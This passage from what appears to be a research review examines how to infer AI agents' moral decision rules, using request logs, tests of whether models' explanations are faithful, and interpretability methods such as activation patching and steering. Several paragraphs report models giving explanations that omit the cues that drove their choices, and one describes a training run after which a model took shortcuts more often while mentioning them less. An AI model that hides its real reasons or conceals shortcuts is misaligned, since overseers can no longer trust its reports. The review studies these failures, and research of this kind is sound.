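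The wording of the menu also affects what agents look up. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Donghua Zhang (2026) tested several recent models in a time-travel game where reading a record could make the event it described impossible to change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of runs, although it played almost perfectly when reading had no such effect. A general reminder under every record reduced the rate to 1%. In a moral task, a note that each request delays the operation could change how much an agent looks up, so the experimenter should try several wordings before attributing a stopping rule to the model.

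### What the log leaves out

An agent can request a fact and then ignore it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), programming agents came across a file containing the solution to their task and often did not use it. In at least half of those attempts, for both models and on all three benchmarks, they never mentioned the file. If an agent allocating kidneys requests a patient's drinking history, the log shows only that the information was available to it. To find out whether the information affected the agent's choice, researchers would need to change the fact or intervene in the network.

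One request can also reveal several cues. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between two products on separate web pages, where the agent could freely see both the price and the customer rating. A visit to one of these pages does not show whether the agent was looking for the price or the rating. A patient file that opens as a single page would have the same problem.

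An agent does not need to request facts that are already in the prompt. If the introduction calls Patient B a retired teacher, the agent can guess that B is the older patient and choose A without making a request. The log would then be empty, even though the agent had used age to decide.

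## What models say about how they decided

A log of requests doesn't show how an agent used the facts it received, but what the agent writes might. Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and all of them will explain a choice afterwards if asked. If this text were reliable, researchers could read it to learn whether a patient's drinking had affected the choice, and they would need far fewer discriminating pairs.

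### Changing a cue and reading the explanation

To test an explanation, a researcher changes a cue, reruns the case to see whether the choice changes, and checks whether the explanation mentions the cue. An explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out a cue that changed the choice. Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed models solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

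Reasoning models write out their reasoning as well as an answer, and the two can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which open-weight models followed a misleading hint. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 88% of these cases but in their answer in only 33%. In 12%, they mentioned it in neither. These figures come from keyword matching, which counts even passing mentions. The counting method can change the results considerably. In *Lie to Me* (2026), overall faithfulness was 69.7% when a language model judged it and 82.6% when measured by a combination of keyword patterns and another model.

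A model can also mention a cue in its explanation without changing its decision. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), researchers edited scenarios in which a model could halt a deployment. When they raised a probability in the scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the increase in 92–97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. These explanations may still be accurate, because a cue can influence a model too weakly to change its decision.

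General descriptions were even less informative. In the first stage of the same experiment, models appealed to expected value in 92–100% of their explanations, so this description could not distinguish models that sought evidence in different ways. A model's claim that it weighed all the factors is poor evidence that it did.

Training can make the written reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Something similar could easily happen with moral choices. If a developer penalizes a model for writing that an old patient has a weaker claim, the model may keep favoring the young but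 give other reasons.

### How much of a change the text accounts for

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) measured how much of a change in models' behavior shows up in their reasoning. The models chose between packages of tasks that earned credits for themselves and for another model, and any model whose balance fell below zero would shut down. In one condition, the prompt said that future partners would see the model's decisions. The researchers then checked whether a response gave reputation or reciprocity as a reason to cooperate.

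Suppose a model cooperates in 40 of 100 cases when its decisions are private and in 60 of 100 when they are public. Half of the public responses mention reputation, and 35 of those 50 cooperate, 15 more than the 20 expected at the private rate. Of the other 50, 25 cooperate, 5 more than expected. Responses that mention reputation therefore account for 15 of the 20 extra cases of cooperation, or 75%.

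For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning the researchers could read, most of the change was usually in responses where it mentioned the motive. One exception was that GLM treated a partner that spent its spare credits on video games differently when deciding whether to give up preferred tasks, but did not clearly attribute this to the video games in its reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the text barely mentioned several changes in behavior, but the researchers had only summaries of its reasoning, which may have left out some of the reasons.

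In one condition, the models were told that they were in an evaluation. GLM's text referred to this in 46% of responses and Claude Fable 5.1's in 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol's text referred to a test in only 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. Every model had received the information, so the absence of a cue from a model's text is weak evidence that the model overlooked it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers more favorable evidence. It tests a model's explanations by giving them to other models, which then predict what the first model will do in an altered case. The explanations helped with these predictions. One dataset consists of Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. But an explanation can lead to good predictions without correctly describing how the model decided. For example, the explanation "I go by age first" would predict every choice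 of a model that actually gives the three kidney cues weights of 4, 2 and 1 and adds them up.

Researchers can also change a model's reasoning. In 30 dilemmas, *MoReBench* (2025) replaced the model's reasoning with an expert's argument for the action the model had not chosen. This could change the final choice, and the paper concludes that written reasoning is moderately faithful in moral cases. The result shows that models respond to reasoning they are given. It is weaker evidence that a model's own written reasoning affects its choice, because that text might only justify a choice the network was going to make anyway.

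### Reporting trained weights

Models' explanations of their choices are hard to grade because nobody knows the true reasons. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training known preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 decision makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes, so Macbeth might like noise and dislike high ceilings. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

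The researchers then estimated the weights the models used from thousands of new choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense does not explain the result.

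Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlation for characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80. Common sense could contribute more to the correlation in the untrained cases, because the same general knowledge can shape both the choice and the report. This would also apply to a model that says age matters most in deciding who gets a kidney.

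These correlations show less than they seem to about whether models report the relative sizes of the weights accurately. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, a report that gives only the direction of each attribute, say +50 for everything the character likes and −50 for everything it dislikes, has a correlation of 0.87 with them. A model could therefore reach 0.74 with reports that contain little information about which attributes matter most. For kidneys, the directions are obvious, and the relative sizes are what needs testing because they distinguish tallying from a weighted sum.

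The format also assumes that the respondent weighs factors. Someone using take-the-best who had to fill in five weights might write 100, 50, 25, 12 and 6, but someone who adds up all the factors could reasonably give the same answer. Training a model on choices made by take-the-best would not remove this ambiguity, because the model could learn steeply declining weights instead of the rule.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a different objection, which Plunkett and colleagues had already acknowledged. Training may have stored a fact about the character's preferences alongside the preferences themselves, and the model may be retrieving that fact without monitoring any decision. Its report could then be accurate about a stable tendency but wrong about a particular choice.

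### Moving between ethical theories

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about 1,200 everyday moral scenarios in four set steps, from identifying the issue to reaching a judgment. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including Kant's theory of duties, utilitarianism (which judges actions by their consequences) and virtue ethics.

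The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55–58% of the time, and only 16–18% of the responses kept the same one throughout. If the labels were drawn at random from five theories, they would change 80% of the time. The reasoning is probably less erratic than these figures make it look, because the leading theory at each step averaged under 30 points, and an even split would give each theory 20. A small difference in wording could therefore change which theory led. All three models shifted toward utilitarianism in the third step, which Huang and colleagues say may partly reflect that step's instruction to consider "multiple perspectives".

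Mixing theories did seem to help. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models and the same step-by-step format, 60.8% of judgments matched the benchmarks' labels when the models could use any theory, compared with 53.4% when they had to stick to one. But identifying the ethical theory in a model's reasoning doesn't identify the cues or decision rule. Utilitarian reasoning about who should get a kidney can be based on years of life alone or on the sum of several benefits, and when a paragraph moves from duty to consequences, the patient's age may appear in both parts.

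Huang and colleagues also trained probes on the two open-weight models. These are simple formulas that use a model's activations to predict something, in this case how the points were divided. Their error was 17–22% lower than that of a baseline that used only the step number. However, the activations came from the last word of each step, after the model had written its argument. The probes may therefore have detected the content of that text, which is not necessarily what produced the judgment.

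The researchers then steered the models by adding to their activations a direction that separated responses with one leading theory from responses that switched between theories. Before steering, the consistent responses were somewhat more accurate in both models. Steering widened this gap in Qwen from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points and erased it in Llama, from 1.3 to −0.2. The steered models were compressed and the unsteered ones were not, so compression could have caused some of the difference. Because the two models gave opposite results, the experiment does not establish that the theories in the text guide the verdict.

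### The same dilemma with and without reasoning

Removing written reasoning is a more direct way to test whether it matters. Li and Shirado (2025) did this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, using the common-pot game from the time-pressure experiments. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of runs when it answered directly and in 33% when it first wrote 15 steps of reasoning. They also compared models with and without built-in reasoning.

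| Models compared | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99% | 93% |

Only the last row compares a model with itself, and it has by far the smallest drop from a high starting point. In the other rows, the models being compared also had different training, which may account for much of the difference. The 15-step result comes from a single model, but the steps could introduce a new goal. In one of the shorter runs, GPT-4o's last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the instructions had not asked it to be selfish.

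Reasoning seems to make newer models' choices follow the payoffs more closely, and whether that looks like greed depends on the game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 and found that they tended to respond more to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. In a version of the game where cooperating was also best for the player, they cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models did not always cooperate.

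Answers without reasoning don't show a fixed generous instinct either. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning cooperated 99% of the time when shown one past round and 25% when shown 80. With 40 rounds, its cooperation rate varied greatly between three runs of the same experiment.

A language model without written reasoning still processes the whole prompt and performs its usual number of calculations for each word, but it cannot write down intermediate results and use them later. It is therefore more like a person without a notepad than a person in a hurry, who might skip a cue or stop thinking halfway.

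For heuristics, this difference could reverse the prediction. The layers of a neural network constantly multiply numbers by weights and add them up, so a model's quick answer may well combine every cue. Take-the-best checks cues one by one and stops at the first difference, a sequence of steps that may be easier for a model to carry out in writing. If so, take-the-best could appear more often with reasoning switched on. One advantage of the model experiment over the human one is that no run can miss a deadline, so the researcher doesn't have to decide whether to exclude slow runs.

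### Turning a report into a test

Explanations are still useful for finding rules to test. Suppose a model gives the kidney to Patient A, the young heavy drinker, and writes that A "has more years ahead, so the drinking doesn't matter". Unlike the choice alone, this explanation suggests that the model may be using age as a stand-in for life expectancy and may be ignoring drinking altogether.

The researcher can check the first claim by giving both patients the same life expectancy. If the model ignores drinking, doubling Patient A's drinks should shift the output probabilities only slightly, as any edit does. The researcher can also delete the remark about years from the reasoning and let the model continue from there. The model's report supports a claim about how it decided only if the results of these interventions match the report. Even then, the deletion test can mislead, because the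 network may have selected Patient A before it generated the first word. Deleting the remark would then change nothing, even if age had determined the choice.

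## Finding and altering moral cues inside the model

A language model processes every cue in a written kidney case, so the claim that it uses take-the-best can't mean that it processes only a few. We have to restate the claim before we can test it inside a model.

### Few cues as a causal claim

The restated claim is that changing a lower cue affects the decision when the options are tied on the higher cue, but not when the higher cue separates them. The effect in ties matters because a model that never responds to drinking, even between patients of the same age, may give drinking no importance.

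Suppose two patients are equally healthy, and the researcher switches which one drinks less from the first patient to the second. The table shows how this changes the probability of choosing the first patient. The take-the-best user ranks age first and slips 10% of the time. The weighted sum has weights of 4 for age, 2 for drinking and 1 for health, and uses the earlier formula for noisy choice with a β of 1.

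| Rule | Patients of the same age | First patient younger |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 90% → 10% | 90% → 90% |
| Weighted sum | 88% → 12% | 99.8% → 88% |

Without noise, these two rules choose the same patient in every pair. The change in drinking's influence distinguishes them, but less clearly than one might hope, because that influence also falls in the weighted sum, from 76 percentage points to 12. When a choice is already almost certain, drinking can change its probability only slightly.

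A better measure is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the first patient's probability to the second's. On this scale, the change in drinking shifts the weighted sum by 4 whether or not the ages are equal, but shifts take-the-best by 4.4 when the ages are equal and by 0 when they differ. The choice of scale matters in practice. In one experiment in *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), an intervention on Qwen 2.5 7B multiplied the odds of a moral choice by 12 but raised its probability by only 0.8 percentage points.

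Log-odds can flatten too, since a network may not add up cues on exactly this scale. The researcher should therefore include an age gap just large enough to decide the choice. At that gap, drinking should clearly affect a model that weighs cues, because its choice is close to even, but should still have no effect on a model that uses take-the-best. If the effect of drinking shrinks without disappearing, neither rule fits exactly.

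### Swapping a cue's activations

A researcher can make this comparison by editing the prompt alone. Activation patching makes the same comparison inside the network, which also helps show where a cue starts to influence the decision and where it stops. A language model has a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). Patching copies some of these lists from one run into another.

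*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple example. A linguist sees a student in one prompt, and an actor does in the other. The model has to complete a second sentence with the person who sees the student. The researcher runs the actor prompt but replaces an activation with the corresponding one from the linguist prompt. If that activation is responsible for the answer, the model should now output "linguist".

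For the kidney case, the experiment would go like this:

1. Write two versions of a case that differ only in how much one patient drinks, with the same number of tokens so that all positions line up.
2. Run both versions and save the activations for the drinking tokens at every layer.
3. Run the first version again, overwrite these activations at one layer with those from the second version, and let the remaining layers finish.
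4. Record the change in log-odds, then make the swap in the opposite direction.
5. Do all of this with patients of the same age and again with patients of different ages.

If the model uses take-the-best with age as the first cue, the change should be large when the ages are equal and zero when they differ. If it uses a weighted sum, the change should be about the same in both cases. Repeating the procedure for age and general health would show the order of the cues, if there is one.

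*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* uses much the same procedure in a non-moral setting. In this 2026 paper, models could seek help in exchange for a stated score loss, and the researchers swapped the activations corresponding to the loss figure in both directions on 512 questions. As controls, they replaced activations with themselves, which should change nothing, and made random changes of the same size to see how much any disturbance matters. They chose the layer beforehand using 128 other questions, so they couldn't pick whichever layer gave the best result.

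A researcher can easily patch the wrong place. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* confirms that the position where patching works moves from the word itself in early layers to the last token of the prompt in late ones. Swapping the drinking tokens in a late layer may therefore not change the choice, even in a model that weighs drinking heavily, because the information has already moved to a later token. The cases with equal ages guard against this mistake. If a swap changes the choice when the ages are equal but not when they differ, at the same layer and position, the researcher has evidently found a place where drinking can affect the choice.

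In a more demanding patching test, the prompt gives the patients different ages, but partway through the network the researcher copies in activations from a case with equal ages. If the age difference was blocking the effect of drinking, drinking should now affect the choice. This result would not prove that the network compares cues in order, since other computations can produce the same pattern.

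### Information a model has but does not use

Patching is one of several methods for studying a network's internals, and they support different conclusions.

| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | fits a simple formula that predicts a property, such as a patient's age, from the activations | the information is present |
| Sparse autoencoder | trains a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features | some pattern in the activations goes with a recognizable concept |
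| Ablation | removes a feature or component, for instance by setting it to zero | the choice depends on it |
| Activation patching | replaces activations with those from another input | the difference between the inputs at that point affects the choice |
| Steering | adds a chosen direction to the activations | a push in that direction is enough to change the choice |

A sparse autoencoder approximates a list of activations as a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b. Each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, each a is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero, so only a few features describe any one input. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it or the words it makes more likely.

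Finding a cue with a probe or a feature doesn't show that the model used it. After reading a kidney case, a model can usually answer a question about how much each patient drinks, so its activations must contain this information even if it chose by age alone. So a successful probe for drinking isn't evidence against take-the-best.

Several experiments show this gap between having information and using it. In La Cava and Tagarelli's study, models made a moral choice after reading about something the character had done earlier. The researchers could use OLMo 2 7B's activations to tell a good past act from a neutral one in 75% of pairs. Yet the good act raised the probability of the moral choice by only 0.9 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from zero. In seven of the eight models, the layer where the past act was easiest to read differed from the layer they selected for steering.

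Features can also predict a model's response far better than they control it. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning, found this in Qwen, where a few features carried most of the signal about how the model would respond. In Llama and Gemma, even the best single feature predicted the response only slightly better than chance.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) uses patching to examine such cases. The researchers took activations from a prompt that stated a constraint explicitly and copied them into a prompt that only implied it and into one where it no longer applied. They required the patch to shift the log-odds by more than 1 when the constraint was implied and by no more than 1 when it no longer applied. Without the second requirement, a patch could pass by pushing every decision the same way, which would not show that the model was responding to the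 constraint.

Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction, by having no effect even though the model uses the information. This may happen if the network stores the information in two places and only one copy is removed. If ablating the drinking cue has no effect when the ages differ, that result is convincing only if the same ablation does have an effect when the ages are equal.

### Features that change how much a model gives

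Researchers have applied most of these methods to the dictator game. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They told the model it was either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker" and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Given 100 units to divide, the model gave away an average of 49.1% when described as generous, 22.1% when described as selfish, and 46.4% with neither description.

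The researchers subtracted the activations for the selfish prompt from those for the generous prompt and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that made up the difference. They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, which changed the amount, wording or adjectives, and kept only the features that appeared every time with the same sign. From these they took the 2,048 strongest, or 0.024% of the total.

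They then sorted these features by the kind of question that activated them. The "System 1" group contained 327 features relatively more active on questions about stereotypes, sentiment and common misconceptions, and the "System 2" group contained 328 relatively more active on arithmetic and multistep reasoning. The names come from a popular distinction in psychology between fast and slow thinking.

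Next, the researchers ran the generous prompt but patched in the feature strengths from the selfish one. Patching the System 2 group lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, about 38% of the gap between the two prompts. Patching the System 1 group lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching a random set of unclassified features of the same size lowered it by 0.6. Patching in the opposite direction raised giving under the selfish prompt, again mostly through the System 2 group.

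The model may still be using a heuristic when it gives, rather than deliberating. Most of the features related to fairness fell into the System 2 group, but Zhang and colleagues warn that their labels don't imply human-like fast and slow thinking. These features make words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, and dividing 100 by two is also arithmetic. A model that followed Gigerenzer's simple rule of dividing a resource equally could therefore rely on exactly these features.

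The effect carried over to other games, so the features are not specific to one prompt. The researchers combined the two groups of features into one steering direction and added it to the activations under a prompt with no character description. In a trust game, where the model decides how much to invest with a partner who may return some of it, adding the direction raised investment from 16.4% of the model's money to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered investment to 2.8%. Contributions to a common pot and offers in a bargaining game also changed as expected, as did giving in versions of the dictator game where each unit given was worth a quarter as much or four times as much to the recipient.

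As a placebo test, the researchers steered the model while it answered three short number puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The answers hardly changed, which suggests that steering does not simply push every number up or down. But these puzzles have correct answers, and an answer the model is nearly certain of is hard to change by steering. A numerical question without a correct answer, such as how many chairs to put in a waiting room, would make a stronger placebo test.

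The main limitation for our question is that the researchers found the features by contrasting a generous character with a selfish one. They never varied a fact about the recipient, such as need or past behavior, to find the features that represented it, so we can't learn from this study how many cues in the situation the model used. Counting features wouldn't answer that either, because in this study changing one word in the prompt produced 2,048 of them. The features may also represent selfishness more than generosity, since the generous character gave only 2.7 points more than the model gave by default.

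How a direction is built seems to affect the results. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, derived an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5-7B from its answers to 50 everyday dilemmas. Adding it raised giving in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Subtracting a little made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more made it more generous again. Their forgiveness direction made the model sound more forgiving in several games, but its choices became less forgiving. Researchers who steer a moral trait should therefore measure the model's choices rather than rely on its explanations.

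### Past deeds as an irrelevant cue

La Cava and Tagarelli came closer to studying a single cue by keeping the decision fixed and varying one fact. In one of their cases, the model plays Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all of it, half or none. The prompt also mentions something good, neutral or bad that Alex did on an unrelated occasion. The researchers combined 360 such acts with 120 decisions, rotated the labels of the three options, and tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

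The past act had a statistically significant effect in five of the models, although it should make no difference to a decision maker who considers only how much money each option returns. The difference between a good and a bad past ranged from 0.1 percentage points in OLMo 2 1B to 15.4 in Gemma 2 9B, and good acts generally made the moral choice more likely. When the prompt attributed the same act to somebody else, the effect was smaller in four models, but three still shifted their choices, so some of the influence may come simply from a good deed appearing in the text.

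In another version, each prompt described three past acts, zero to three of them good. The log-odds of the moral choice generally rose with the number of good acts. This looks like tallying, because a model that stopped at the first good act would not respond to a second. But a model that used only the most recent act would show a similar rise on average if the good acts came in random positions. The acts are also cues of the same kind, so the result doesn't show whether the model still uses a weak cue once a stronger one has distinguished the options.

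The researchers also built a steering direction from the difference between good and neutral pasts. At a moderate strength, adding it to prompts with a neutral past raised the probability of the moral choice by up to 17.1 points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4. A matching direction built from pleasant experiences with no moral content usually had less effect, so the result is not just a response to good news. In seven of the eight models, adding the direction had a larger effect than describing a good past, so the steering effect is a poor estimate of how much the cue normally affects the choice.

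### Foundations, ethical theories and trolleys

Other researchers have looked inside models for moral concepts broader than cues. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They examined five concerns that are the foundations of morality in one psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged the model's activations on about 200 short scenarios involving it, then subtracted the average for scenarios about something else.

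Adding one of these directions to a model's activations raised its score for the corresponding moral foundation on a questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score. The change was close to linear in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering with ten sparse autoencoder features, tested in four of the models, matched or exceeded the effect of the full direction in 17 of 20 cases.

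These results suggest that models represent different moral concerns separately, as a cue-swapping experiment requires. In one Llama model, the features for care were closer to the level of a cue, with separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress. But a questionnaire has no pair of options that differ on several cues, so it can't show whether a model that responds to both suffering and fairness weighs them against each other or decides by one alone. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology and other values, so a researcher who swaps "loyalty" might be changing several things at once.

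In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked whether three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters internally distinguish two kinds of moral question. One kind asks whether an action is acceptable in light of a given social rule, and the other asks the model to consider the outcomes for the people involved. Shi found one direction that tracked the kind of question and another that tracked whether the action was acceptable, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Steering along the first direction shifted Qwen's judgments about 2.3 times as much as steering along random directions did.

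The internal distinction may depend largely on wording. On newly phrased questions, the probe identified the type correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% for a simple keyword search. Ablating the two directions had almost no selective effect, so the model did not need them for its judgments. The rule and the consequences called for opposite answers in only 10 scenarios. Steering corrected three of the ten answers to the rule questions and changed none of the others.

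Shi's design provides little evidence about how many cues a model uses, because the question itself specifies what kind of reason to consider. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) has the same limitation for a different reason. The researchers edit points in the network where the processing of utilitarian and duty-based questions separates, and measure success by whether the model's answer names utilitarianism or deontology (the ethics of duty). This measures which theory the model mentions, and a model could mention either one after using few cues or many.

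Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded the model's most active neurons on 54 moral prompts without altering the neurons. They then counted how many had descriptions, written earlier by an automated system, that mentioned ethics. About 5% did, whatever the type of prompt. In 31 versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one, the most active ethics neuron typically ranked third overall. It typically ranked ninth in the other prompts.

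This ranking is fragile. When the researchers relabeled a single neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people, the typical rank in the trolley prompts dropped from third to sixth or seventh. They also had no prompts without moral content for comparison. The 5% figure doesn't mean that ethics plays a small part in the decisions or that the model uses few cues, since a neuron that responds to medicine or numbers can carry morally relevant information.

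The trolley prompts are more relevant to heuristics. The researchers always set five lives against one and varied either the switching mechanism or who the people were. If the model decided by number alone, neither change should matter, but 19 of the 31 responses recommended intervening, one recommended against it, and 11 made no clear recommendation. The model was less confident in several versions that changed the people. Editing the prompts this way resembles the half of the cue-swapping test in which the higher cue separates the options. However, the researchers kept only one response per prompt, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also never made the numbers equal, and a version in which the one person is the decision maker's sibling may introduce a cue that outranks numbers.

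Dasdan and colleagues hypothesize that a prompt's vocabulary determines which family of neurons is most active, and that the model then answers within that frame. They say that testing this would require patching or ablation. Changing the mechanism rearranged the eight most active neurons more than changing the people did, but simple word overlap between the prompt and the neuron descriptions would predict the same result.

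### How close anyone has come to the full test

We found no study that runs the full cue-swapping test on a moral heuristic, swapping the lower cue's activations both when the higher cue is tied and when it is not. A few studies include parts of this test.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested language models for a well-known human bias. When someone knowingly causes a side effect without caring about it, people are more likely to call it intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful. On a scale from 0 to 10, three models trained to follow instructions rated harmful side effects as 1.60, 1.67 and 3.83 points more intentional than helpful ones. The versions without that training showed gaps of about half a point or less.

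The researchers then copied activations from the earlier version of each model into the later one. Doing this at the best layer reduced the gap to zero in two models and to 0.03 in the third. Because the procedure replaces everything the later model has computed up to that point, the result shows that the gap depends on what further training did to the layers below, but not that the bias sits in that layer. The result also doesn't show how the harm cue combines with others, because the researchers swapped activations between two models rather than between two values of a cue.

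*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applies patching to moral verdicts within a single model. The model judges whether a story's author is in the wrong, and the researchers test how a user's suggestion influences the verdict. They patch the tokens of the question and also filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation, which is a useful precaution because information moves between positions. But a user's suggestion is a form of social pressure, and testing take-the-best requires at least two morally relevant facts that can conflict.

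*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) is the most promising lead. The researchers trained a very small network, with two layers and about 104,000 parameters, on people's choices in the Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars, and it predicted 77% of those choices. Each token represents a type of character, their number and their group. They used causal interventions to measure how much each type of character influences the decision, and looked for the small parts of the network that produce the final moral score.

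The average influence of each type of character would not distinguish take-the-best from a weighted sum, because a lower-ranked cue has some influence under both rules. The researcher would have to compute separate averages for cases where a higher-ranked cue, such as the number of people in each group, is tied and cases where it is not. This network suits that comparison because its input is already a list of cues, so the researcher can change a child into an adult without changing any wording. If age stopped mattering when the numbers differed, that would show how this network reproduces the choices of a large and varied crowd. A language model that has learned about children, cars and blame from ordinary text might combine the same cues quite differently.

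## When different computations give the same choices

Several computations besides take-the-best could lead a model to give the kidney to the younger patient in every pair. The model may have picked up the verdicts from its training text. It may add up age, drinking and health with weights of 4, 2 and 1, which gives the same choice as age-first take-the-best in all 28 pairs. Or it may contain hundreds of narrow rules, each covering certain ages or drinking habits, that together usually favor the young. This ambiguity is the main objection to inferring a heuristic from an AI agent's choices, and evidence from inside the network only partly resolves it.

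### Memorized verdicts

In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues called the worry about memorized answers the "facsimile problem". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations).

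UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed the co-author Joshua May, describes the tests he and his colleagues propose. Researchers should write new questions that a model would get wrong if it guessed from familiar cases. One example is an artificial insemination that makes a child's father also the child's half-brother, as can happen when the grandfather is the sperm donor. Researchers should also reword and reformat each scenario, and change both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Monday.

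In the kidney survey, a stored list of 28 verdicts could reproduce every choice made by age-first take-the-best. The list would not cover patients aged 34 and 61, or a pair that differs on a cue the survey never used.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) varied wording and morally relevant details separately. In one of its three scenarios, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak. Its instructions tell it to wait for a legal review, but waiting could cause serious harm. The researchers wrote the scenario in five wordings and at five levels of harm, and ran each combination 100 times. None of the nine models tested behaved coherently across all three scenarios, and rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by as much as 99 percentage points. If a model's choices depend that much on wording, it is too early to ask which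 rule it uses.

Passing such a test would be evidence that a model isn't relying on memorized wording, but it would not show which rule the model uses. Libert and colleagues require that as the harm increases, the model's verdict either stays the same or changes without changing back. Take-the-best and a weighted sum both meet that requirement.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports more favorable evidence about what models notice. When frontier models were asked to write grading rubrics for moral cases, they included 83–89% of the considerations in rubrics written by people, and many others. Models therefore seem unlikely to miss most of what matters, but a model could list ten considerations and still base its decision on only one.

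### Comparing a network with a small program

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, presents it as a way to avoid "just-so" stories about what happens inside a model. The test has five steps.

1. Write the candidate algorithm as a small program with named intermediate variables, such as "which patient is younger".
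2. Pick a part of the network that might hold each variable.
3. Take two cases. Run the program on the first case, but give one variable the value it has in the second, and note the answer.
4. Run the network on the first case, but copy in the matching part's activations from the second, and note the answer.
5. Repeat this with many pairs of cases. The score is the share of swaps in which the network and the program give the same answer.

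Ordinary activation patching tests whether swapping activations affects the choice. Causal abstraction is a stricter test because the network has to give the answer the program predicts after every swap, including swaps that should change nothing.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, used this method on Alpaca, an early language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca had to say "yes" if a given price was in a given range and "no" otherwise. They wrote four programs that all solve this task perfectly, so the programs can't be distinguished by their answers.

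Copying an intermediate result from one case into another can distinguish programs that give the same answers. Suppose the task is to say whether a price is between $3 and $8. The right answer is "no" for both $2 and $9. One program checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit. If we copy the result of the lower-limit check from the $9 case into the $2 case, both checks succeed and the program answers "yes". Another program calculates the middle of the range and measures how far the price is from it. The middle is $5.50 in both cases, so the answer is still "no" after we copy it.

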